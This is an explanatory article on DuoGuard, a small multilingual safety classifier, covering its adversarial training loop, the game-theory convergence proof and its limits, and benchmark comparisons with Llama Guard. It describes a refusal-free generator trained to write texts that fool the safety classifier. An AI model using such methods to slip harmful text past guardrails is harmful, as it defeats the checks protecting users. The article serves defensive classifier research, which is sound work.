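# DuoGuard: training a multilingual safety classifier against a text generator

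## What is DuoGuard, and what problem was it built to solve?

DuoGuard is a family of three small, freely downloadable models that detect harmful text going into or coming out of a language model. The name also refers to the method used to create their training data. Yihe Deng, Yu Yang, Junkai Zhang, Wei Wang and Bo Li, of the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Illinois and the company VirtueAI, released it in February 2025. Labelled safety data is plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. *DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang et al., 2025) tried to fill this gap for French, German and Spanish by having a second language model write new examples and keeping the ones the detector got wrong.

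### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier labels text going into or out of another language model as safe or unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot can use one to check the user's prompt before the chatbot gets it and the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. If the classifier flags either, the company's software can block the message, replace it with a refusal or log the exchange for human review. The chatbot usually has its own safety training, so the classifier is a second line of defence. Because it checks every message, it needs to be small and cheap to run.

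The two checks can give different results. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. A guardrail should let the harmless question through but flag the reply because it encourages theft. Inan and colleagues built the Llama Guard classifier at Meta partly because the moderation tools of the time, which had been developed to police online content, did not treat the two checks as separate.

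Llama Guard is a language model that generates its verdict as text. Given an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, it outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories (for the tiger reply, the code for criminal planning). An operator can switch from checking prompts to checking replies by rewording the instruction, and can also edit the category list. Google's ShieldGemma works in much the same way, answering yes or no to whether a text breaks a given policy. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes models built on Gemma 2 that cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The later *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, and Llama Guard 4 takes both text and images.

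DuoGuard classifies text rather than generating it. Deng and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5, a multilingual language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last layer of a language model normally gives a score to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. The researchers replaced that layer with one that has 12 outputs, one for each category of harm, and a single pass through the network produces all 12.

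This contrast is a little less sharp in practice, because an operator can get a score from Llama Guard 3 by reading the probability of the first token, without waiting for the rest of the verdict, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains. The bigger difference is probably flexibility. A Llama Guard user can add a category by writing a few lines in the prompt, though the model may not apply it well, while adding one to DuoGuard requires training it again.

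DuoGuard also takes only one text at a time. Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, offers DuoGuard and other guardrails through a common software library. Mozilla.ai's *DuoGuard* page says that the model does not accept a prompt and a reply as a pair, while its *Llama Guard* page describes a model that does. Some replies are harmful on their own, such as advice to rob a zoo, but a reply such as "yes, double the dose" is harmless or lethal depending on the question. An operator could paste the question and answer together before passing them to DuoGuard, but would not know which half set off the flag.

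### From 12 scores to one verdict

The model card, or documentation page, for the smallest of the three DuoGuard models includes a code example that tests the prompt "How to kill a python process?" This is a programmer's question about stopping a running program. It is a sensible test because a crude filter would wrongly flag it for the word "kill".

The code first splits the question into tokens and drops any beyond the first 512, so the end of a long document never reaches the model unless the user raises the limit. The network then produces 12 logits, one for each category, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns each logit z into a probability. A logit of −3 becomes about 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. The function treats each category separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1, and a text can score high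 on several categories or none. The code labels the text unsafe if the largest probability is above a threshold of 0.5, and safe otherwise.

The card gives the code without its output, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the python question gets a logit of −2 for violent crimes and lower logits for the other 11 categories. The largest probability is then 0.12, and the question passes. If the word "kill" raised the violent-crimes logit to 0.4, the probability would be 0.60, and the programmer would get a refusal even if the other 11 scores were low.

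Because DuoGuard uses only the highest category score, a text that scores 0.45 in six categories passes, but one that scores 0.51 in a single category is flagged. Deng and colleagues point out that an operator can move the threshold or set a separate one for each category. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

The card names these 12 categories:

- violent crimes
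- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- specialized advice (medical or legal advice, for example)
- privacy
- intellectual property
- indiscriminate weapons
- hate
- suicide and self-harm
- sexual content
- jailbreak prompts, meaning prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules

The first 11 categories match the list for Llama Guard 2 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, in the same order and nearly the same words. Only the jailbreak category was added. Deng and colleagues write in their appendix that there are 12 subcategories, but they list only 11, leaving out "Hate". This looks like a mistake in the write-up, since their training formula sums over 12 classes and the released model has an output for hate.

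### Recall, false positives and F1

Suppose a test has 40 unsafe texts and 60 safe ones, and a classifier flags 36 of the unsafe texts and 12 of the safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe texts that it flags, is 36/40, or 0.90. Its false positive rate, the share of safe texts that it flags, is 12/60, or 0.20. It flags 48 texts in total, so its precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, is 36/48, or 0.75.

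F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.82, which researchers often multiply by 100 and write as 82. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision.

A classifier that flags everything can still get a high F1 if the test has few safe texts. The formula doesn't count safe texts that were correctly let through, such as the 48 in the earlier example, so F1 depends heavily on the test's mix of safe and unsafe texts. On a test made up entirely of unsafe texts, a classifier that flags everything has a recall and precision of 1, which gives a perfect F1 of 1.0. On a test that is half safe and half unsafe, its recall is still 1 but its precision drops to 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its false positive rate on the balanced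 test is 1, which shows that it flags every safe text. That rate can't be computed on the all-unsafe test because there are no safe texts.

The mix of safe and unsafe messages also affects F1 in deployment. If the classifier from the example, with its recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.20, screens 10,000 messages of which 1% are unsafe, it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 9,900 safe ones. Fewer than one in 20 flagged messages is actually unsafe, and F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.08 even though the classifier is the same. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of unsafe messages in the test, and it is more informative when reported with the false positive rate.

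### The shortage of labelled data outside English

A classifier of this kind learns from examples that someone has already labelled safe or unsafe. Deng and colleagues collected theirs from 34 open datasets and removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their tests. These labelled examples are the seed data, the stock from which the second model later works. They divide by language as follows:

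| Language | Labelled examples | Share | English examples for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,679,516 | 81.4% | 1 |
| French | 183,919 | 8.9% | 9 |
| Spanish | 107,052 | 5.2% | 16 |
| German | 92,793 | 4.5% | 18 |

Qwen2.5 already handles all four languages, and 25 others, because Alibaba trained it on text in them. So the base model can read German, but it lacks training in telling unsafe German text from safe German text.

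The counts probably understate the gap, because the data also differ in kind. The English sources include prompts that people typed into chatbots, jailbreak attempts and questions that researchers wrote to provoke dangerous answers. The unsafe material in the other three languages tends to be hate speech, toxic comments and the titles of pornographic videos. One multilingual collection of red-teaming prompts (prompts that testers write to draw out harmful answers) covers French and Spanish, but none of the 13 sources that DuoGuard lists as multilingual has such prompts in German. Several of the French sources contain only harmless text, such as everyday instructions and questions about Belgian law, so the French total overstates the amount of unsafe French text.

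DuoGuard addresses a gap in *open* safety data for languages that otherwise have plenty of data. Spanish and German, which Deng and colleagues call "lower-resource" languages, are short of data only compared with English. The label can mislead, because a low-resource language is usually one with little text or labelled data to train on, such as Khmer or Yoruba. The German seed examples alone outnumber, by more than six to one, the 13,997 annotated prompts and responses that Inan and colleagues collected for the first Llama Guard. Meta has since trained Llama Guard 3 for eight languages, including French, German and Spanish. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model that can already write the target language, which Khmer may lack.

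Safety datasets also contain few harmless texts that merely sound dangerous, even in English, and a classifier trained on few such texts may learn to react to single words. To guard against this, Deng and colleagues added medical and legal questions to the seed data as safe examples. They also used a set of Reddit posts by suicidal people as unsafe examples, but removed some of the posts with the words "kill" and "suicide" so that the model would not rely on those words alone. The python question is a small test of whether these precautions worked.

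### Publication and releases

This second shortage became more prominent when the paper changed its name. *DuoGuard: A Two-Player RL-Driven Framework for Multilingual LLM Guardrails* first appeared online in February 2025 (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). It was published in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The new title replaces the model's name and the word "multilingual" with the game theory, and the new abstract lists false alarms on sensitive but safe English text alongside the lack of data in other languages.

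The models have been public since February 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. All three use the same 12 categories:

- DuoGuard-0.5B, built on Qwen2.5, with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). This is the main model, and the one against which the second model wrote its examples.
- DuoGuard-1B-Llama-3.2-transfer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2.
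- DuoGuard-1.5B-transfer, built on a larger Qwen2.5.

The last two names include "transfer" because those models learned from data produced with the 0.5B classifier in the loop. The two Qwen-based models are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the Llama-based one is under Meta's own licence.

The data came out later, when two datasets appeared on Hugging Face around March 2026. Their files date from February 2025, so DuoGuard's developers seem to have uploaded them then and made them public a year later. One is the seed data, with about 2.2 million rows, somewhat more than the 2.06 million that the paper's counts add up to. The other has 1.12 million rows of synthetic data (model-written examples) from the first round of training. Its dataset card contains only a licence line, so readers have to consult the paper to learn how the rows were produced.

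It is less clear whether the training scripts are public. In the 2025 abstract, the researchers promised to release code, model and data through a GitHub repository. In the conference checklist, they answered "Yes" when asked whether they provide the code needed to reproduce the main results. Neither statement establishes that the scripts for the full training loop can be downloaded, and the code on the model card only runs the finished classifier. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for the second model and many of the training settings, which would give a reader a fair start on rebuilding the loop.

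## How do the generator and the classifier train each other?

DuoGuard's training loop (Algorithm 1 in Deng and colleagues' paper) alternates between a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier, which has already learned from the seed data, and a generator. The generator is Dolphin, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whose developers left out the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It has to write hate speech and criminal requests on demand in several languages, which an ordinary chatbot would refuse to do.

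### One round of the loop

The researchers give the generator a labeled English seed, such as the safe question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", and a target language. They instruct it to write safe or unsafe text, depending on the seed's label, in the same subject area. The text should be about as long as the seed and natural for speakers of the target language. The generator writes eight new texts rather than translating the seed, so a German text might be a question about sharpening garden shears. Each text gets the seed's label, in this case "safe".

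The current classifier then labels all eight. Suppose it correctly passes six and wrongly flags two. Only those two join the training set, marked safe. Once the generator has worked through the seeds, the researchers retrain the classifier from scratch on the seed data plus every mistake collected so far, presumably starting from the original Qwen2.5 model rather than random weights. They also train the generator to write more texts like the two that fooled the classifier, and the next round begins with both updated models.

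The researchers update the classifier and the generator on the same batch of texts, so the generator learns to fool the previous version of the classifier. The new version may already classify those texts correctly, which is a reason to run the loop more than once.

Keeping only the mistakes also changes the balance of languages. English made up 81% of the seed data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data, which was 35% German, 27% French and 24% Spanish. The classifier probably made more mistakes in the languages it had seen least, though the mix also depends on how many texts the generator wrote in each.

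### Why each text needs a harm rating

The weak point of this scheme is that a rewrite inherits the original's label even if its meaning changes. The generator might turn the knife question into a question about stabbing someone, and the label would still be "safe". A classifier that flagged the rewrite would be right, but the loop would count that as an error and train the next classifier to label the text safe.

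Such errors accumulate because the loop keeps only the texts on which the classifier and the label disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator writes 1,000 texts from safe seeds and 40 of them are harmful. A classifier that flags 90% of harmful texts and 5% of safe ones will flag 36 of the 40 and 48 of the other 960. The loop keeps all 84 as "safe" examples, and 43% of them have the wrong label, compared with 4% of the original batch. A better classifier can increase this share. If it flagged only 1% of safe texts, the loop would keep the same 36 mislabelled texts but only about 10 correctly labelled ones.

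Deng and colleagues therefore filter the texts first. The original generator, without any training from the loop, rates each text from 1 (absolutely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). They keep a text from a safe seed only if it gets a 1 or 2, and a text from an unsafe seed only if it gets a 3 or more. They also drop texts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. Because Dolphin still sometimes refuses, they drop texts with refusal phrases such as "I apologize" as well.

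If the rating caught 30 of the 40 harmful texts in the example and removed no safe ones, 9 of the 57 remaining "mistakes" would be mislabelled, or 16%. That is much lower than 43%, but it depends on a good rater, and the rater here is a copy of the model that wrote the texts in the first round. A harmful text that this model wrongly treats as harmless can pass both steps. The rating instruction in the paper's appendix also seems to contain a mistake. It asks about French language and culture, even though the rest of the template has a blank for the language. If the researchers ran it that way, the model rated German and Spanish texts by a standard written for French.

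The ratings also affect what the generator learns. The researchers sort the eight texts from each seed into four levels, based on whether the text fooled the classifier and whether its rating matches its label:

- Level 1: the text fooled the classifier and its rating matches. This is the preferred kind.
- Level 2: the rating matches, but the classifier got the text right. This kind is dispreferred.
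- Levels 3 and 4: the rating contradicts the label, whether or not the text fooled the classifier.

Without the rating check, the generator could most easily "fool" the classifier by turning a safe seed into harmful text. Training would then push the generator to produce mislabeled examples, and each round would add more of them.

### From pairs of texts to a reward

The generator learns from these levels through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one dispreferred. Deng and colleagues chose it over PPO, an older method that has the model write and score new texts throughout training, because DPO is more stable and cheaper to run. For a preferred text w and a dispreferred text l from the same seed, DPO minimises this loss:

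−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l))])

Here p is the probability that the generator writes a text, p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy of the generator, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as w becomes more likely and l less likely, relative to the reference. With a small beta (β), the generator must move further from the reference to lower the loss. Two of the paper's equations have "argmax" for the training losses, but the algorithm minimises them. If the classifier gets all eight texts for a seed right, there is no preferred text, so the seed gives no pair.

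In the theory, the preferences come from a reward, which is minus the log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label:

r = −log p(correct label | text)

A text that the classifier gets right with probability 0.9 earns 0.11, and one that it gets right with probability 0.2 earns 1.61. The classifier's training minimises the same quantity, so the generator's gain is the classifier's loss. This turns the loop into a minimax game:

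min over classifiers, max over generators: E[−log p(correct label | text)] − β × KL(generator ‖ reference)

E is the average over the texts that the generator writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the same texts. It is 0 if the generator matches the reference and grows as the generator moves away. Beta controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

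For any fixed classifier, the best generator is given exactly by multiplying the reference generator's probability for each text by p(correct label | text)^(−1/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose only two texts are possible, the reference generator writes each half the time, and the classifier's correct-label probabilities are 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. At a beta of 1, the best generator writes the second text 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as often as the first.

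The 4.5 to 1 split scores highest on the objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. An even split has an average reward of 0.86 and no penalty, so it scores 0.86. Writing only the second text gives a reward of 1.61 and a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.92. The 4.5 to 1 split gives a reward of 1.34 and a penalty of 0.22, for a score of 1.12.

Beta changes the result enormously:

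| Beta | Odds in favour of the text that the classifier finds harder |
|---|---|
| 82 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.16 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 million to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10^65 to 1 |

With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as preference collapse. A generator in that state would repeat one trick text per seed, which is poor training data. Deng and colleagues set beta to 0.01, which in theory is close to no penalty. Their generator probably never came near collapse, because they trained it for only one pass over the pairs in each round, with a very small learning rate (5 × 10^−7).

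### What the convergence theorem proves

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a generator and a classifier such that neither can improve its score by changing alone. The paper proves that the game has such an equilibrium and that, for a suitable beta, the two updates converge to it linearly, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

An equilibrium exists because the objective is concave for the generator, which maximises it, and convex for the classifier, which minimises it. It is concave for the generator because the average reward is linear in the generator's probabilities and the KL penalty, which is convex, is subtracted. It is convex for the classifier because −log is a convex function. Neither player can therefore get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two players reach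 the same value whichever of them chooses first, and the strategies that achieve this value form an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues also reach this result through Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

An equilibrium can exist without the updates ever reaching it, so the second part needs a different argument. One update maps a classifier to the best generator against it, and the other maps a generator to the best classifier against it. If the combined map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, then repeating it leads to the same point from any start. For example, the map x → x/2 + 1 halves the distance to 2 each time, whatever number x starts from.

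The proof bounds how far each map can stretch distances and multiplies the two bounds. The combined map is a contraction if

4 / (δ × β × γ^(1+1/β) × α) < 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- β is the strength of the KL penalty.
- γ (gamma) is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to either label for any text.
- δ (delta) is a lower bound on the sum by which the best generator's formula rescales its results. That sum is never below 1, so 1 is always a valid choice.
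- α (alpha) is a lower bound on how often the generator writes each possible text, averaged over the seeds. These frequencies add up to 1, so alpha cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of possible texts.

### How far the theorem is from the training

In the abstract of the conference version, Deng and colleagues write that they "rigorously demonstrate convergence to a Nash equilibrium". The proof covers only values of beta that meet the condition. In the two-text example, with delta at 1, gamma at 0.1 and alpha at 0.5, the highest value it can have with two texts, beta must be above about 82. At that setting, the best generator writes the harder text 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, so the classifier gains almost nothing from it. At the beta of 0.01 used in the experiments, the left side of the condition is about 8 × 10^103, when it should be below 1.

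The gap is wider with realistic values. The seed-trained classifier's errors on French tests clustered at probabilities near 0 and 1, so gamma would have to be far smaller than 0.1. With a gamma of 0.001, beta would have to be about 8,000 in the two-text example. The number of possible texts raises the required beta even more. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10^51 ten-token texts alone. Alpha shrinks accordingly, so beta would have to exceed 10^52.

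The theorem therefore does not cover the training that Deng and colleagues ran. The training may still work, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be much stricter than it needs to be. Suppose there is one safe seed and one unsafe seed, and the generator can write only text A or text B. If it writes A slightly more often from the unsafe seed and B slightly more often from the safe one, the best classifier treats A as a sign of the unsafe label. The best generator then favors B for the unsafe seed, the classifier adjusts, and the cycle repeats. The formulas imply that each exchange reverses which text the generator favors and divides the log-odds of its choice by beta. The swings die out whenever beta is above 1, far below the 82 that the theorem requires. At a beta of 0.01, the swings grow. If the generator starts by writing A 51% of the time from the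 unsafe seed, it writes B 98% of the time after one exchange, and the two models never settle.

In the theory, each new classifier trains only on the generator's latest texts, while Algorithm 1 keeps the seed data and all earlier mistakes. This probably helps, because a classifier trained on A in one round and B in the next is then less likely to forget A. The small training steps also stop the generator from moving all the way to its best response.

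The preference pairs depart from the theory in a less favourable way. In the theory, the text with the higher reward wins only with a certain probability, so the text at 0.2 beats the text at 0.9 about 82% of the time. In practice, a text that fooled the classifier always beats one that did not, and a narrow miss counts the same as a gross error. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved the result that the DuoGuard proof uses to connect DPO with the penalised reward. They also showed that if one text always wins, the best policy under DPO gives the losing text a probability of zero at any beta, so the penalty that the convergence theorem relies on has no effect. They mention stopping the training early as one practical remedy, and a single pass with small steps has a similar effect. The DuoGuard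 settings also include an "RPO alpha" of 0.4, which in common training software adds a term, absent from the game in the theorem, that directly raises the probability of preferred texts.

The proof also assumes that each player can set each of its probabilities independently. Real networks share their parameters across all texts, so correcting the score of one German insult can shift the score of a medical question, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best response. The classifier in the proof has a single safe-or-unsafe output, while DuoGuard has 12.

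Another gap is that the equilibrium is about predicting the labels texts inherit from their seeds, which may not match whether the texts are harmful. The ideal classifier in the proof gives each text a probability of being unsafe equal to the share of its appearances that come from unsafe seeds. If the generator wrote the same harmless sentence equally often from safe and unsafe seeds, the ideal classifier would give it a 50% probability of being unsafe. Only the harm rating, which is not part of the proof, ties the inherited labels to actual harm.

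Deng and colleagues report scores for only two rounds after the initial training on seed data. The theorem does apply to the two-text example with a beta of 83, but even there it guarantees only that two rounds close one or two percent of the distance to equilibrium.

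## How did DuoGuard compare with Llama Guard in its authors' tests?

Deng and colleagues tested the 0.5B DuoGuard against four other guardrail classifiers: Llama Guard 3 (1B and 8B), Llama Guard 2 (8B) and ShieldGemma (2B). DuoGuard had the highest average F1 in all four languages. In English it beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model 16 times its size, by 11.5 points. More than half of that lead came from one of the six tests, and Llama Guard 3 8B beat DuoGuard on two of the others.

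### The six tests

- XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, much like the python question.
- OpenAI Moderation is a set of texts that OpenAI labelled when it built its own content filter.
- ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to a chatbot.
- BeaverTails contains questions and chatbot answers with human safety labels.
- RTP-LX tests for toxic language in many languages.
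- XSafety is a set of safety tests that its creators translated from English.

The first four exist only in English, so Deng and colleagues translated them into French, German and Spanish. A German average therefore comes mostly from text translated from English. Translation can weaken slang or lose the wordplay that makes a sentence hateful, but the label stays the same.

The average weights each test equally, whatever its size. The comparison doesn't include false positive rates. It also has no error bars, so it is hard to know how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same classifier again.

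### Average scores

| Model | Parameters | English F1 | German F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 43.1 | 36.8 |

In Spanish, DuoGuard averaged 72.7, compared with 45.0 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 37.0 for ShieldGemma. In French, it probably averaged 73.9, compared with 44.6 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 37.4 for ShieldGemma. The French figure is uncertain because a second table in the paper lists DuoGuard's average as 71.9 in French and 73.9 in German. Its six German scores average 71.9, so the two figures look swapped.

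In the abstract of the conference version, Deng and colleagues put DuoGuard's lead in English at "nearly 10%". The difference between the scores is 11.5 points, or 18% in relative terms, so the abstract understates the result.

They also report that DuoGuard has the smallest decline outside English, but their chart measures every model against DuoGuard's English score. A model that does worse than DuoGuard in English therefore shows a deficit even in English. When each model is compared with its own English score, Llama Guard 3 8B loses 2.1 points in German and DuoGuard loses 3.0.

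DuoGuard's average drop from English to German is only 3.0 points because its XSafety score rises from 48.5 to 60.4. On the other five tests, it loses 6.0 points on average, while Llama Guard 3 8B loses 2.0. DuoGuard still has the higher overall average in German, but these scores are weak evidence that its performance drops less than Llama Guard's when the language changes.

### Where the lead comes from

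| Test | DuoGuard, English | Llama Guard 3 8B, English | Difference, English | Difference, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | +43.2 | +37.1 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | +16.1 | +13.4 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | +16.0 | +10.4 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | +8.0 | +22.6 |
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | −6.1 | −7.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | −8.2 | −12.6 |

Without RTP-LX, the English lead falls from 11.5 points to 5.2, and the German lead from 10.6 to 5.3.

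Part of the RTP-LX gap probably comes from different definitions of "unsafe". Llama Guard's standard categories include hate but not ordinary insults or swearing, which a toxicity test may well count. Llama Guard loses points here when it passes a rude but otherwise harmless sentence, even though its policy allows it. DuoGuard's seed data includes several collections of toxic comments, and the researchers mapped their unsafe examples onto the 12 categories. This part of DuoGuard's lead is a real advantage only for operators who want to block rudeness as well as dangerous requests.

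A classifier can also get a high F1 by flagging heavily if the test has few safe texts. Deng and colleagues do not give the share of unsafe texts in RTP-LX or XSafety. If 85% of the RTP-LX texts were unsafe, a classifier that flagged everything would score 91.9, slightly above DuoGuard. That doesn't mean DuoGuard flags everything, but readers would need its false positive rate, not just its F1, to know how often it flags safe texts.

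The same uncertainty has the opposite effect for XSafety. If all its texts were unsafe, F1 would depend only on recall, and DuoGuard's 48.5 in English would mean that it caught 32% of them. DuoGuard would still have done better than Llama Guard 3 8B, which would have caught 25%, but both results would be poor.

### Training and test data from the same sources

BeaverTails and ToxicChat each have a training set and a test set, and DuoGuard's seed data includes both training sets. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with the test data, which answers the concern that DuoGuard had memorised test items. But DuoGuard still had the advantage of learning from the same kind of text as the test sets, labelled by the same people under the same rules.

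BeaverTails is an example of how particular those rules can be. Three people labelled each question and answer as a pair, and they sometimes disagreed. To get labels for single texts, the researchers counted a question as safe if all its labels were "safe", and as unsafe otherwise. They counted an answer as unsafe only if all its labels were "unsafe", and dropped the other answers. If they prepared the test set in a similar way, DuoGuard had already been trained on its labelling rules, and there is no particular reason to expect Llama Guard to follow them. DuoGuard would also have some of this advantage on the German and French versions, because the generator wrote its new texts from the same seeds.

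Without these two tests and RTP-LX, the remaining tests are XSTest, OpenAI Moderation and XSafety. On those three, Llama Guard 3 8B averages 69.3 in English and DuoGuard 67.2. In German, DuoGuard leads 67.4 to 66.4. Three tests are too few to rank the models, and the choice of which tests to drop can change the ranking. Still, DuoGuard has half a billion parameters and roughly ties with a model that has 8 billion, which is a good result, though more modest than an 11-point lead.

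XSTest is the benchmark closest to the python question. DuoGuard's F1 score on it in English was 82.3, below Llama Guard 3 8B (88.4) and Llama Guard 2 (88.8), even though DuoGuard's seed data included SCOPE, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to flag by mistake. It is unclear from the F1 scores whether DuoGuard's extra errors were false alarms or missed threats.

### The odd scores of Llama Guard 3 1B

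The results look much more one-sided against models closer to DuoGuard's size. Deng and colleagues write that DuoGuard beats Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma by more than 30% on average, but the claim about Llama Guard is doubtful.

Llama Guard 3 1B averaged 45, while random guessing would score about 50 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. Its averages in the four languages were within 0.6 points of each other, whereas ShieldGemma's average was about six points lower outside English. A model whose verdicts barely depended on the text would produce this sort of pattern. Surprisingly for such a weak model, Llama Guard 3 1B had the highest XSafety score of all five models in every language (62.3 in English, against DuoGuard's 48.5).

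Llama Guard 3 1B has an average F1 of 70.8 on GuardBench, an independent leaderboard for guardrail models, over six datasets in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Its lowest score is 65.9. These datasets differ from those in the DuoGuard paper, so the two averages are not directly comparable. A different mix of safe and unsafe texts could explain some of the gap, but more than 25 points seems too large for that alone. The DuoGuard researchers may have made a mistake in running the model, such as using the wrong prompt format, which small generative classifiers can be sensitive to. This is a guess, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to the comparison with Llama Guard 3 8B, whose scores look more normal.

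### Speed and size

DuoGuard took 16.47 milliseconds per input and Llama Guard 3 8B took 58.88, which makes DuoGuard about 3.6 times faster. But Deng and colleagues report a speedup of 4.5 times, both in the abstract and alongside these timings.

ShieldGemma has a quarter of the parameters of Llama Guard 3 8B but took almost as long, at 57.83 milliseconds. Something besides size must have affected the timings, perhaps the software or the length of the instructions each model has to process. Llama Guard's time would also depend on whether the researchers had it generate its whole verdict or stopped it at the first token. DuoGuard's speed advantage is not in doubt, because a small model that needs one pass should be faster, but the exact ratio probably wouldn't carry over to another company's servers.

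Memory may matter as much as speed to a small operator. DuoGuard's weights take up about 1 gigabyte and an 8B model's about 16 gigabytes, at the two bytes per parameter usual for these models.

The researchers also trained two larger classifiers on the data that the loop had produced with the 0.5B model:

| Classifier | English | French | Spanish | German | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
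| DuoGuard 0.5B (Qwen2.5) | 74.9 | 73.9 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| DuoGuard 1B (Llama 3.2) | 75.7 | 74.4 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| DuoGuard 1.5B (Qwen2.5) | 76.2 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |

(The French and German figures in the first row are probably in the correct order.) Tripling the size of the Qwen model raised its average score by only 1.4 points. The texts that one small classifier misclassified evidently also worked for training others, including one from a different model family, so a developer would not need to repeat the whole loop for each new model.

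Deng and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong generalization", the idea that a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The term is generous here, because the small classifier only selected the texts, while the labels came from the seeds. The researchers also write that the synthetic data significantly improves the 1.5B model, but they give no score for a 1.5B model trained on the seed data alone, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

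### What the seed data contributed

The researchers ran ablations, retraining the classifier with one component changed or left out, to find out which components mattered. In one set, they trained only on seed data and tested only on the OpenAI Moderation test. A classifier trained on English alone scored 51.3 on the French version of the test, and adding the French seed data raised the score to 65.2.

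French data also helped in Spanish and German, but the paper gives two sets of figures for the gains. In the main text, they are 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German. In the chart's caption, Spanish rises from 36.9 to 62.8 and German from 31.9 to 59.6, gains of 25.9 and 27.7. These larger gains may include the effect of adding Spanish and German data too. With either set of figures, safety training in one language carries over to others, and a classifier needs less data in each language than it would if it learned them separately.

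Adding Spanish and German seed data improved scores in those two languages but slightly lowered overall performance. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller share of English and French in the mix.

The researchers also found that the seed-trained classifier did best in English, where it had the most data, and worse in Spanish and German. They take this as evidence that the shortage of data causes the gap. It probably contributes, but a trend across four languages is weak evidence, and English had other advantages. Four of the six tests were written in English and translated into the other languages.

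### What the first round contributed

The most informative ablation compares three classifiers, all with the same base model:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Seed data only | 63.3 |
| Seed data plus everything the generator wrote in round one | 64.1 |
| Seed data plus the filtered mistakes from round one | 70.8 |

The researchers do not say which languages these averages cover. If they cover all four, as seems likely, the seed data alone brought DuoGuard roughly level with Llama Guard 3 8B, which scored 63.4 in English and 61.3 in German. A large part of DuoGuard's performance came from the two million labelled examples that the researchers collected and cleaned before using the generator.

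The first round then added 7.5 points, with the largest gains in Spanish and German. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right texts rather than from adding more of them. The number of German examples would have grown about fivefold, since the released first-round data has 1.12 million rows and about 35% of the first-round texts were German. But the classifier trained on everything the generator wrote had at least as much German text, and it gained only 0.8 points over the seed data.

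It is less clear which part of the choice of texts mattered. The classifier that scored 70.8 trained on texts that had passed the filters and fooled the previous classifier, while the one that scored 64.1 trained on all the texts. The comparison lacks a run that used all the filtered texts, including those the classifier got right. A score near 70.8 in that run would mean the gain came mainly from the harm rating and the other filters, while a score near 64.1 would mean it came from choosing texts that fooled the classifier, which is the method's central idea.

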